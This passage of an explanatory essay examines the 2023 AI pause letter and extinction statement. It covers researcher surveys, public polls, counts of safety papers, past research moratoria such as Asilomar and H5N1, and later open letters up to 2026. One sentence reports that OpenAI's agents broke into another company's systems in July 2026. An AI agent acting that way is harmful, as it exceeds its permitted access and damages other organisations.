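Trump's government also began talking to China about the subject. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. Neither government presented it as a step towards a pause, and Trump said that week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

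The dialogue is still relevant to the critics' objection that China would never join a pause. Since the letter appeared, China has signed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to exchange information with the United States about AI accidents. This is far less than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres, or Chinese inspectors into American ones, which a verifiable halt would probably require.

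## Surveys of researchers and the public, and counts of safety research

Most of the people who would have to adopt a new research norm are the thousands of researchers who publish papers on AI but signed neither text and don't run a company. Surveys are the best evidence of what they think. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed them about eight months before the pause letter and again four months after the extinction statement.

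### AI Impacts' surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The summer 2022 survey had 738 participants, all of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023, AI Impacts added four more venues and 2,778 people took part. Adding venues probably had little effect on the results, since authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers.

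In December 2024, AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in a series that began in 2016. It published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

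AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in two ways. In one question, it had respondents assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. In the other, it asked directly for the probability that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a version of this second question about losing control of AI systems, and in 2023 others got one limited to the next hundred years.

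Only 149 people received the general version of the direct question in 2022, too few for a good comparison. The table therefore uses the five-outcome question for 2022 and 2023, and the direct question for 2023 and 2024.

| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Extremely bad outcome: median | 5% | 5% | – |
| Extremely bad outcome: mean | 14% | 9% | – |
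| Extremely bad outcome: share giving 10% or more | 48% | 38% | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version: median | – | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general version: mean | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, all versions: share giving 10% or more | – | about 47% | 51% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

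The roughly 47% figure is the average of the 2023 results for the three versions (47%, 51% and 41%), weighted by how many people answered each.

The averages don't show how widely researchers disagreed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that in 2023 the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. With views this far apart, neither LeCun nor Bengio could claim to speak for the field.

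### Which changes are real

The first surprise is that researchers gave lower probabilities of an extremely bad outcome after the two texts than before them. The share who put it at 10% or more fell by ten points. Chance can produce a gap between two samples even when opinion hasn't moved, and the usual measure of how large such gaps tend to be is the standard error:

√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 2,704) ≈ 0.023,

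where 559 and 2,704 are the numbers of people who answered the question in each year. A gap of more than about twice this, or 4.5 points, is unlikely to be chance, and the actual gap was more than double that.

This doesn't prove that researchers became calmer. About a quarter of the 2022 respondents didn't answer the question, compared with 3% in 2023. If those who answered in 2022 were more worried than those who didn't, the earlier figure was too high. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers had moved slightly away from extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But if the texts had caused a large increase in the typical researcher's fear of extinction, the October 2023 survey should have shown it, and it showed no such increase.

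Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. The jump was this large mostly because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who received the general version gave 10% or more, just short of half, so the median fell on the next popular answer, 5%. Only a few more people had to answer 10% or more to move the median to 10%. Across all versions, the share giving 10% or more rose by between four and five points, a little more than chance would normally produce, provided AI Impacts distributed the versions in similar proportions both times.

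Concern probably increased somewhat, but only after October 2023. That increase is hard to credit to the letter and the statement, which were months old by then and had no visible effect in the survey taken soonest after them.

Support for safety research barely moved either. The rise from 68% to 70% and then 72% is well within sampling error. The large change, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, came before either text existed. However, the question could miss a real change in opinion, because AI Impacts asked whether society should prioritise safety research more than it currently does. If safety research grows and the same share of people still want more, their idea of the right amount has gone up too.

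### How fast researchers want AI to progress

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removes the worry about rivals, which did much to undermine the pause letter, so the question is close to a test of whether researchers would want a joint slowdown if somebody could arrange one.

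| Preferred pace | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

The three groups were of similar size in both years. In 2023, only 5% chose "much slower", the answer closest to a halt. That share had risen to 9% by December 2024, according to Portfolio. The increase would be larger than sampling error if at least about 310 people answered the question each time, which is likely in surveys of this size. The fall in support for faster progress is less certain, partly because the reported shares for 2024 add up to only 97%.

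AI Impacts has no result for this question from before the letter, so nobody can tell whether the letter changed these preferences. But the results do show that few published researchers supported a halt half a year after the letter, even assuming everyone would slow down together. The letter's drafters thought competition kept people from stopping, though most researchers didn't want to slow down.

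A preference is also different from a norm, which in Bicchieri's account depends on what people believe others do and expect of them. These questions measure researchers' own opinions. To measure a norm against dangerous training runs, surveyors would have to ask researchers what share of their colleagues would disapprove of such a run, and compare their guesses with the colleagues' own answers.

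AI Impacts asked researchers to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", though nearly half of those who gave odds in the same survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. This looks a bit like the situation Krueger described, in which researchers were privately worried but saw worry as a mark of ignorance. Still, many respondents probably had the general public in mind, as Grace and colleagues suggest. The figure was 55% in 2023, so if the extinction statement made concern more respectable among researchers, it had little effect on their answers to this question.

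### Who answers such surveys

About 15% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 responded, according to a reader's comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, and about 10% in 2024. The reader objected that researchers who don't care about AI risk may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but the check used traits known in advance, so it couldn't directly compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't.

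Suppose that researchers who put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond to the 2023 survey as everyone else. Their true share would then be 31%, rather than the 47% the survey found. That is a large error, but almost a third of the field would still put that risk at 10% or more.

Samples can be much less representative when people join them because of the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of the audience at an event on the topic at Harvard. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average.

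A constant bias in who responds to AI Impacts' surveys would affect the measured level of concern more than the trend. But the bias may have changed. By late 2023 the subject was famous and divisive, which may have affected who wanted to give an opinion on it. The 2024 sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, whose norms matter most for large training runs. Portfolio notes that these companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

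### Why the surveys can't isolate the two texts

Grace and colleagues list both texts among the events of the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, along with the launch of ChatGPT and the first government moves towards regulation. OpenAI released GPT-4, the model the pause letter was about, eight days before the date on the letter. Even with monthly surveys, it would have been hard to separate the letter's effect on opinion from GPT-4's.

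The largest change in the surveys seems to be a response to new models rather than to the letter or the statement. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better than people moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the next fourteen months it moved by thirteen years, a change too large to be due to chance. Researchers could try ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves and get new evidence about what machines could do, which neither the letter nor the statement contained.

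Separating the effect of the texts from other causes would require comparing researchers who had seen them with otherwise similar researchers who had not. AI Impacts could have shown the extinction statement and its signatories to a random half of its respondents before asking about risk, much as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines. That would have measured the effect of reading the statement once, but not the effect of the common knowledge that the Center for AI Safety wanted the list of signatories to create.

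### Other surveys of researchers

Several other surveys show that results depend heavily on the question asked. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because someone can estimate a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about deepfakes. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The early signatories of the pause letter had similar priorities.

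*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study of specialists, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers in between. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the 272 participants put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% if nobody introduces more safeguards, with a catastrophe defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This figure can't be compared with AI Impacts' 10%, because the study recruited people who already worked on harm from AI, some of whom had nominated themselves, and because $100 billion in losses is far short of extinction.

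For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers agreed much less about remedies, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will find it even harder to tell whether anyone is showing restraint.

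In the most recent survey to ask about slowing down, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026. Nearly 40% thought developers should slow work on the most advanced systems, the Romanian site Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This was probably the same survey, in which case more than one in ten wanted to stop altogether.

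That is more support for restraint than AI Impacts found in 2024, but Cybernews asked what should happen, while AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic. Cybernews also ran its survey within weeks of Amodei's call to slow down and OpenAI's pause in training. If researchers' opinions did shift in 2026, those events are much more likely causes than anything published in 2023. Even then, almost half of Cybernews's respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

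### How much safety research there is

Counts of published papers are a useful check on the surveys, because a researcher who changes subject risks months of work and perhaps a career, while giving an opinion takes little effort. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) counted the safety papers among 69,290 that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Three of the conferences specialise in ethics and society, and the rest cover machine learning and language technology.

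A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability, or none of these. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Ethics included studies of discrimination and privacy.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
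|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The share grew far faster after 2023 than before, by about two and a half percentage points a year. It was already rising, and roughly doubled in 2023, when many of the accepted papers predated the letter. The classification looks reliable enough to support this. When a second language model from a different company repeated the first sorting on a sample, the two models agreed in 98% of cases on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics. They agreed less on which papers to remove in the second pass, but Silva found the same upward curve without that step.

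The timing is as consistent with an effect of ChatGPT as with an effect of the two texts, but the papers' topics favour ChatGPT as the explanation. Almost three quarters deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red teaming, or training models to behave as intended. A company that sells a chatbot needs this work whether or not it fears extinction, and academics had little chance to study how to trick chatbots before good ones existed. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about the control of uncooperative AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk, which are the topics closest to what the signatories of the extinction statement warned about.

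Part of the growth may also come from how safety research is defined. A paper on fooling an image classifier counts as reliability research, because the classifier is a narrow system, but a paper on fooling a large language model can count as safety research. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some of them would have been counted as safety researchers without changing their interests much.

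Even so, the figures are good evidence that safety is no longer a fringe subject. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at the mainstream conferences, where acceptance helps people get jobs, and in 2025 the field had more accepted papers than AI ethics. The professional climate has changed from the one Krueger remembered, though perhaps less for work on extinction, which few of these papers are about.

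The counts also bear on whether warnings about extinction crowd out work on present harms. Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics and neglects harm to Black people. None of the safety papers mentions a Black community in its abstract. But ethics kept its share of accepted papers, at around 5% to 7%, while safety grew. At the mainstream conferences alone, the ethics share was lower, at 4.2% in 2025. At least in published research, safety seems more to have grown quickly alongside ethics than to have replaced it, though the pattern could be different for grants and jobs.

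None of this amounts to restraint, because a laboratory can publish excellent interpretability research and start a larger training run in the same week. The research may even help it sell the resulting model. The conferences would also be poorly placed to enforce restraint. Organisers could refuse papers that rely on very large training runs, but the companies capable of such runs already publish less there and would lose little by staying away.

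### What the American public thinks

Nearly all the early signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed wanted above all to reach the public. Much of the American public saw AI as a threat to humanity by October 2025, when a Yahoo News/YouGov poll asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% called it somewhat or very likely, and 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control.

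These answers are hard to compare with the researchers' percentages. Someone who calls an event "somewhat likely" might mean 20% or 70%, and people can answer an online poll with little thought. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A person can like the current version of a technology and fear where it is going without contradiction, but this fear evidently doesn't stop many people from using it.

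The public is also more pessimistic than the experts about AI's more ordinary effects. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. A warning from scientists may have made the public's fears more respectable, but many people had other reasons to dislike AI, such as its threat to their jobs.

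Support for government action on AI is very high when the question is broad. NDTV reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. That 83% would include both people who want labels on deepfakes and people who want to halt GPT-4's successors, so the figure can't show how many would support the pause letter's request.

The same institute also found that 65% of respondents thought American companies should pace their AI development even if China did not agree to do the same. Most Americans apparently don't find Schmidt and Trump's argument about China decisive, though a poll can't show how many would still hold that view after a year of headlines about Chinese models pulling ahead.

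## Comparison with earlier research moratoria and later open letters on AI

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter said that scientists had stopped dangerous work before. Its examples, listed in a footnote, were human cloning, changes to inheritable human DNA, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new abilities in order to study them. Eugenics is an odd example, because it was largely a political programme about who should have children, and no group of researchers paused it. When people asked whether there was a precedent for a pause, the institute's staff cited a better example, the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar in California.

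### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, could copy the virus's DNA. When the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan, he telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), recounts that Berg consulted colleagues and then postponed that part of the experiment. This was almost three years before he asked other scientists to pause their work.

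By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing DNA much easier, and scientists at a summer conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Berg. By then, other laboratories were asking Stanford for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the requests came from scientists planning the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, which shocked him. The requests also gave him advance notice of what other groups intended to do, which no AI laboratory had in 2023.

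Berg met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. He later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. That July, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter in *Science* asking scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, in combinations not already found in nature. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or other hosts. They admitted the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that complying would delay or even end some worthwhile research.

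Biologists could tell from the ingredients of a planned experiment whether the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA covered it, whereas a laboratory trying to follow the pause letter had to guess how powerful a model would be before training it. Two of the 1974 letter's eleven signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had just shown how to splice genes into plasmids, so the people best able to do the restricted experiments were among those promising not to. Almost none of the pause letter's signatories were in a comparable position to train the models it covered.

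The scientists who received the request thought it applied to them. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signatories a 16-page reply, copied to hundreds of other biologists, in which he pledged to stop the experiments of the first type that he was already doing. In London, Ephraim Anderson was furious because Nature had dropped a word when it printed the letter, which made it seem to ban his long-standing research. His complaint suggests that he did not feel free to ignore the request.

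The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and as "universally observed". Berg's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), an essay for the Nobel Prize's website, also says it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories at the time, so it would be safer to say that no breach came to light, which cannot be said of the pause called for in 2023.

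### How the scientists ended it

The committee had asked for an international meeting early in 1975, so scientists who paused their research knew roughly when they could debate resuming it. About 150 scientists came to Asilomar on 24 February, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The meeting was quarrelsome. James Watson, who had signed the July letter, called for ending the halt without the strict categories that one working group had proposed, and Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months. The argument about how to make the experiments safer was more productive. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die if they escaped. Several specialists stayed up late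 on the second night and by morning had designed a safer virus on paper. The pause letter called for a halt in the hope that it would lead to this kind of work.

The scientists also had a self-interested reason to agree. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show that scientists could finish what they had begun. Members of the activist group Science for the People had sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Critics later made a similar accusation against AI executives, saying they supported regulation so that they could write the rules themselves.

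On the last morning, Brenner asked for a show of hands on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". Most hands went up. Four or five people voted against the full statement that followed, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the original letter. Cohen said he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The halt had lasted 216 days from the original letter's publication to that vote, about a month longer than the minimum the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

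### Money, rules and three accusations

The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They sorted experiments by danger and gave each a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out). They also set levels of biological containment, and the middle level required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not substantially relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978.

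Officials wanted the research to go ahead. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that Fredrickson, then director of the NIH, issued the guidelines before his staff had finished assessing their environmental impact because he thought it most urgent to let scientists continue. Congress and several states considered laws but passed none. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but nearly everyone in the American field had it, and the agency could withdraw it.

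It soon had reason to consider doing so. In May 1977 researchers at the University of California publicised an experiment in which they had put a rat insulin gene into bacteria. Other scientists wondered how they had done it so quickly under the rules, since a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar work. That October, The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the California researchers had admitted breaking the rules.

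That December the NIH withheld money from Charles Thomas, a Harvard professor, because he had missed a deadline for certifying his laboratory, according to Dahl's *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* (1977). It gave the money back after finding "no evidence" that his laboratory practices broke the rules, Hays reported in *NIH Restores Funding to Former Harvard Scientist*. The most serious case was that of Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who used recombinant genes on patients in Israel and Italy in the summer of 1980 without permission from his university or the NIH. The penalty was $162,283 in withheld funding, according to *GAB Decision 340*, a federal ruling on an appeal. Cook-Deegan discusses all three cases in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written for a report on human cloning.

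Scientists stopped in July 1974, before the NIH had any rules to enforce, and penalties seem to have come only later. Control of funding therefore doesn't fully explain why the moratorium worked. Worry about the next grant may have helped, since the committee had the academy's endorsement and had asked the NIH to write guidelines.

Biologists' need to publish may have mattered more. In 1974 they worked mostly for credit, which they could get only by publishing, and publishing would reveal what they had done and roughly when. The Californians gave themselves away by getting results too soon. An AI company can train a forbidden model, use it internally or sell access to it, and profit without disclosing how it made the model.

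Berg doubted that the Asilomar method would work elsewhere. He thought it had succeeded because the scientists doing the experiments raised the alarm, at some sacrifice to themselves, and because they acted before a permanent opposition had formed. The 2004 disputes over stem cells and modified crops involved "economic self-interest" and deep moral disagreement, and he expected a similar conference on them to end in acrimony. He wasn't writing about AI, but AI in 2023 also involved strong economic self-interest.

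The feared diseases never appeared, and by Berg's count scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments by 2004 without a documented hazard to public health. Opponents of an AI pause can reasonably cite this as a scare about harm that never occurred, and its supporters can reply that seven months was a short delay for finding out. Fredrickson argues that the scientists of 1975 should not be judged by the absence of epidemics or by the later benefits, since they had to decide without knowing about either.

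### Bird flu, edited babies and mirror bacteria

Flu researchers also agreed to a voluntary pause in 2012. The year before, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, and an American advisory board wanted the journals to leave out the details. On 20 January 2012, the two men and 37 colleagues announced in Science and Nature that they would stop this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The signatories were largely the people who had to comply, few laboratories had the equipment for the work, and the NIH had funded both projects. As in the 1970s, a breach would probably have become known through a publication.

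The researchers gave up less than it might seem, because Fouchier and Kawaoka had done the famous experiments before the pause and published them during it. The researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013 with a letter to a journal, although those with American funding had to wait for new rules. In October 2014 the American government suspended funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and two other viruses. Scientists could not end this suspension themselves, and it lasted until December 2017.

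Human genome editing differs because the call for a moratorium followed a scandal. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. The following March, eighteen scientists and ethicists writing in Nature asked governments to ban the creation of genetically modified children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Berg signed, as did Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two pioneers of the editing method CRISPR. The proposed ban exempted laboratory research that did not lead to a pregnancy. None of the signatories was trying to create a genetically modified child, so signing did not interrupt their work.

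Governments never adopted the common moratorium, so there was none to formally end. But many countries already had their own prohibitions. In a 2020 survey of policies worldwide, Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited heritable genome editing, a few with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A private clinic could in principle pay for an edited pregnancy and keep it secret. The public learned of the earlier experiment only because a journalist found it and He Jiankui wanted fame. Few others are known to have tried, probably more because of law and professional disgust than because of the letter in Nature.

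The most recent biological case concerns a hypothetical organism, the mirror-image bacterium. Its proteins would be made of right-handed building blocks, whereas those in known living things are almost entirely left-handed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that immune systems might fail to notice such a bacterium and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it. They recommended that nobody make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to fund attempts. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

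The restraint on mirror bacteria is impressive, but it came early. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, no company was selling anything that depended on them, and anyone who tried to make them would need years of work that colleagues could notice. Stopping at that stage means giving up much less. The restraint has continued so far, but it hasn't really been tested.

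### Letters on AI after May 2023

Most later open letters on AI asked for something other than a pause. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, called for three US policies on AI. In February 2024, the institute joined The Elders, a group of former statesmen, in asking world leaders to take a longer view of AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. That letter, which did not ask any laboratory to stop work, collected 2,672 signatures.

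In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to speak about risks. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns to anyone but the companies that might be ignoring them. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, allow open criticism, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

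Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI. All four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name. Ramana Kumar, one of the three DeepMind researchers who had signed the pause letter, also signed this one, but had left the company by then. A year after the extinction statement, OpenAI researchers could say under their own names that AI might kill everyone, but they apparently could not openly accuse their employer of being careless about that risk. Such accusations are more useful for enforcing a norm than general warnings are. California's law on frontier AI now protects some employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks.

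The next large petition, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, was released in October 2025 and went further than the pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". These conditions specify when the prohibition would end, which Yudkowsky had found missing from the pause letter, but nobody has said how to measure either one. The preamble also borrowed the extinction statement's aim of creating "common knowledge" of how many people shared a view.

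The institute's website showed 134,015 signatures in August 2026. The statement's page has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition. The lower figure is probably an older count, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put the total at over 50,000 soon after the launch. The center called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that they included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not among the signatories at the launch.

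Stuart Russell played down the request, saying in The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement reads much like the warning about mirror bacteria, since until there was good evidence of safety, both would forbid something that nobody could yet make. The difference is that several of the world's richest companies were openly trying to build superintelligence. In March 2026 the institute published a broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which drew support from trade unions and religious groups but likewise came from people who trained no models.

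Employees of frontier AI companies published their own letter in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories wrote that competition pressed each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world deliberately slow the most advanced AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on the first day, and the total later reached 1,386.

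The employees did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The 2023 letter had demanded a verifiable pause without the tools to verify it, and the employees wanted the tools first. This order is sensible, but it is also convenient for companies, which can support developing the tools for a pause without ever having to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the employees' letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, though the letter does not commit them to do so.

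In October 2026, some 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for stricter measures. According to the Hungarian news site Infostart, they argued that the industry's voluntary promises were not enough and proposed a body that would set containment standards for every developer and publish reports of serious incidents. They wanted the most advanced models to start out cut off from outside networks and under independent supervision. The request resembles the NIH's containment rules more than the pause letter, since research could continue under containment. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU's AI Act was already fit to deal with the risks.

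### Who started signing, and who stopped

Bengio and Russell supported nearly all of these texts. They signed both of the 2023 texts and endorsed the employees' letter of 2024. Hinton has changed his position the most of the leading scientists, since he did not sign the pause letter but signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Steve Wozniak and Yuval Noah Harari signed the pause letter and the call for prohibition, but not the extinction statement. Yann LeCun has opposed these texts as consistently as Bengio and Russell have supported them. He declined to sign in October 2026 because he thought the recent incidents pointed to engineering mistakes, not to a threat to human existence.

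The largest change is among company scientists. Meta's leaders signed neither text in 2023, but Shengjia Zhao, the company's chief AI scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026. So did Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Some staff were blunter than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. Two years earlier, OpenAI employees had made less alarming statements anonymously, but they were also criticising the company, whereas in 2026 it supported their position. The letter appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which gave people a new reason to sign.

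Company heads were more selective. Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 and *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, but he did not sign the pause letter or, at its launch, the call for a prohibition. Leaders of the frontier companies have signed when a text called for action by governments or by nobody in particular, and have mostly not signed when it would have stopped their own work. By contrast, the biologists who signed in 1974 and 2012 did so to say that they had stopped their own work.

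### What the cases with restraint have in common

The table puts the cases together. In every AI case the money came from the companies themselves and their investors.

| Case | Who had to act | Were signatories halting their own work? | Who controlled the money | How a breach would show | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Molecular biologists | Yes | Mostly the NIH in the United States | Publications, requests for materials | Seven-month halt, then guidelines |
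| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | A small group of flu researchers | Yes | The NIH and other public funders | Publications, grant records | One-year halt, then new funding rules |
| Edited babies, 2019 | Governments and clinics | No | Often private clinics | A birth, if anyone disclosed it | No common moratorium; few known attempts |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Biologists and funders | Some | Public and charitable funders | Years of preparatory research | Some work abandoned; nobody could yet make one |
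| Pause letter, 2023 | All AI laboratories | Almost none | The companies | Announcements, later estimates of compute | No pause |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Nobody named | No | The companies | Nothing to breach | No halt requested |
| Right to warn, 2024 | AI companies | No | The companies | Complaints by staff | No halt requested |
| Superintelligence, 2025 | Nobody named | Almost none | The companies | Hard to see from outside | No prohibition |
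| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The American government | No | The companies | Nothing to breach yet | No halt requested |
| 400 scientists, October 2026 | AI developers, under a new body | Almost none | The companies | The proposed register of incidents | Too recent to judge |

Only the first two rows show a clear halt to work that people were able and eager to do. In both, the leading researchers stopped their own experiments, the forbidden work was easy to recognise in advance, a public agency funded much of it, and anyone who broke the moratorium could gain little without publishing. The pause letter had none of these advantages. The potential losses from delay were also larger, since a company that delays a model could lose its investors, whereas a biologist who delays a paper loses some prestige.

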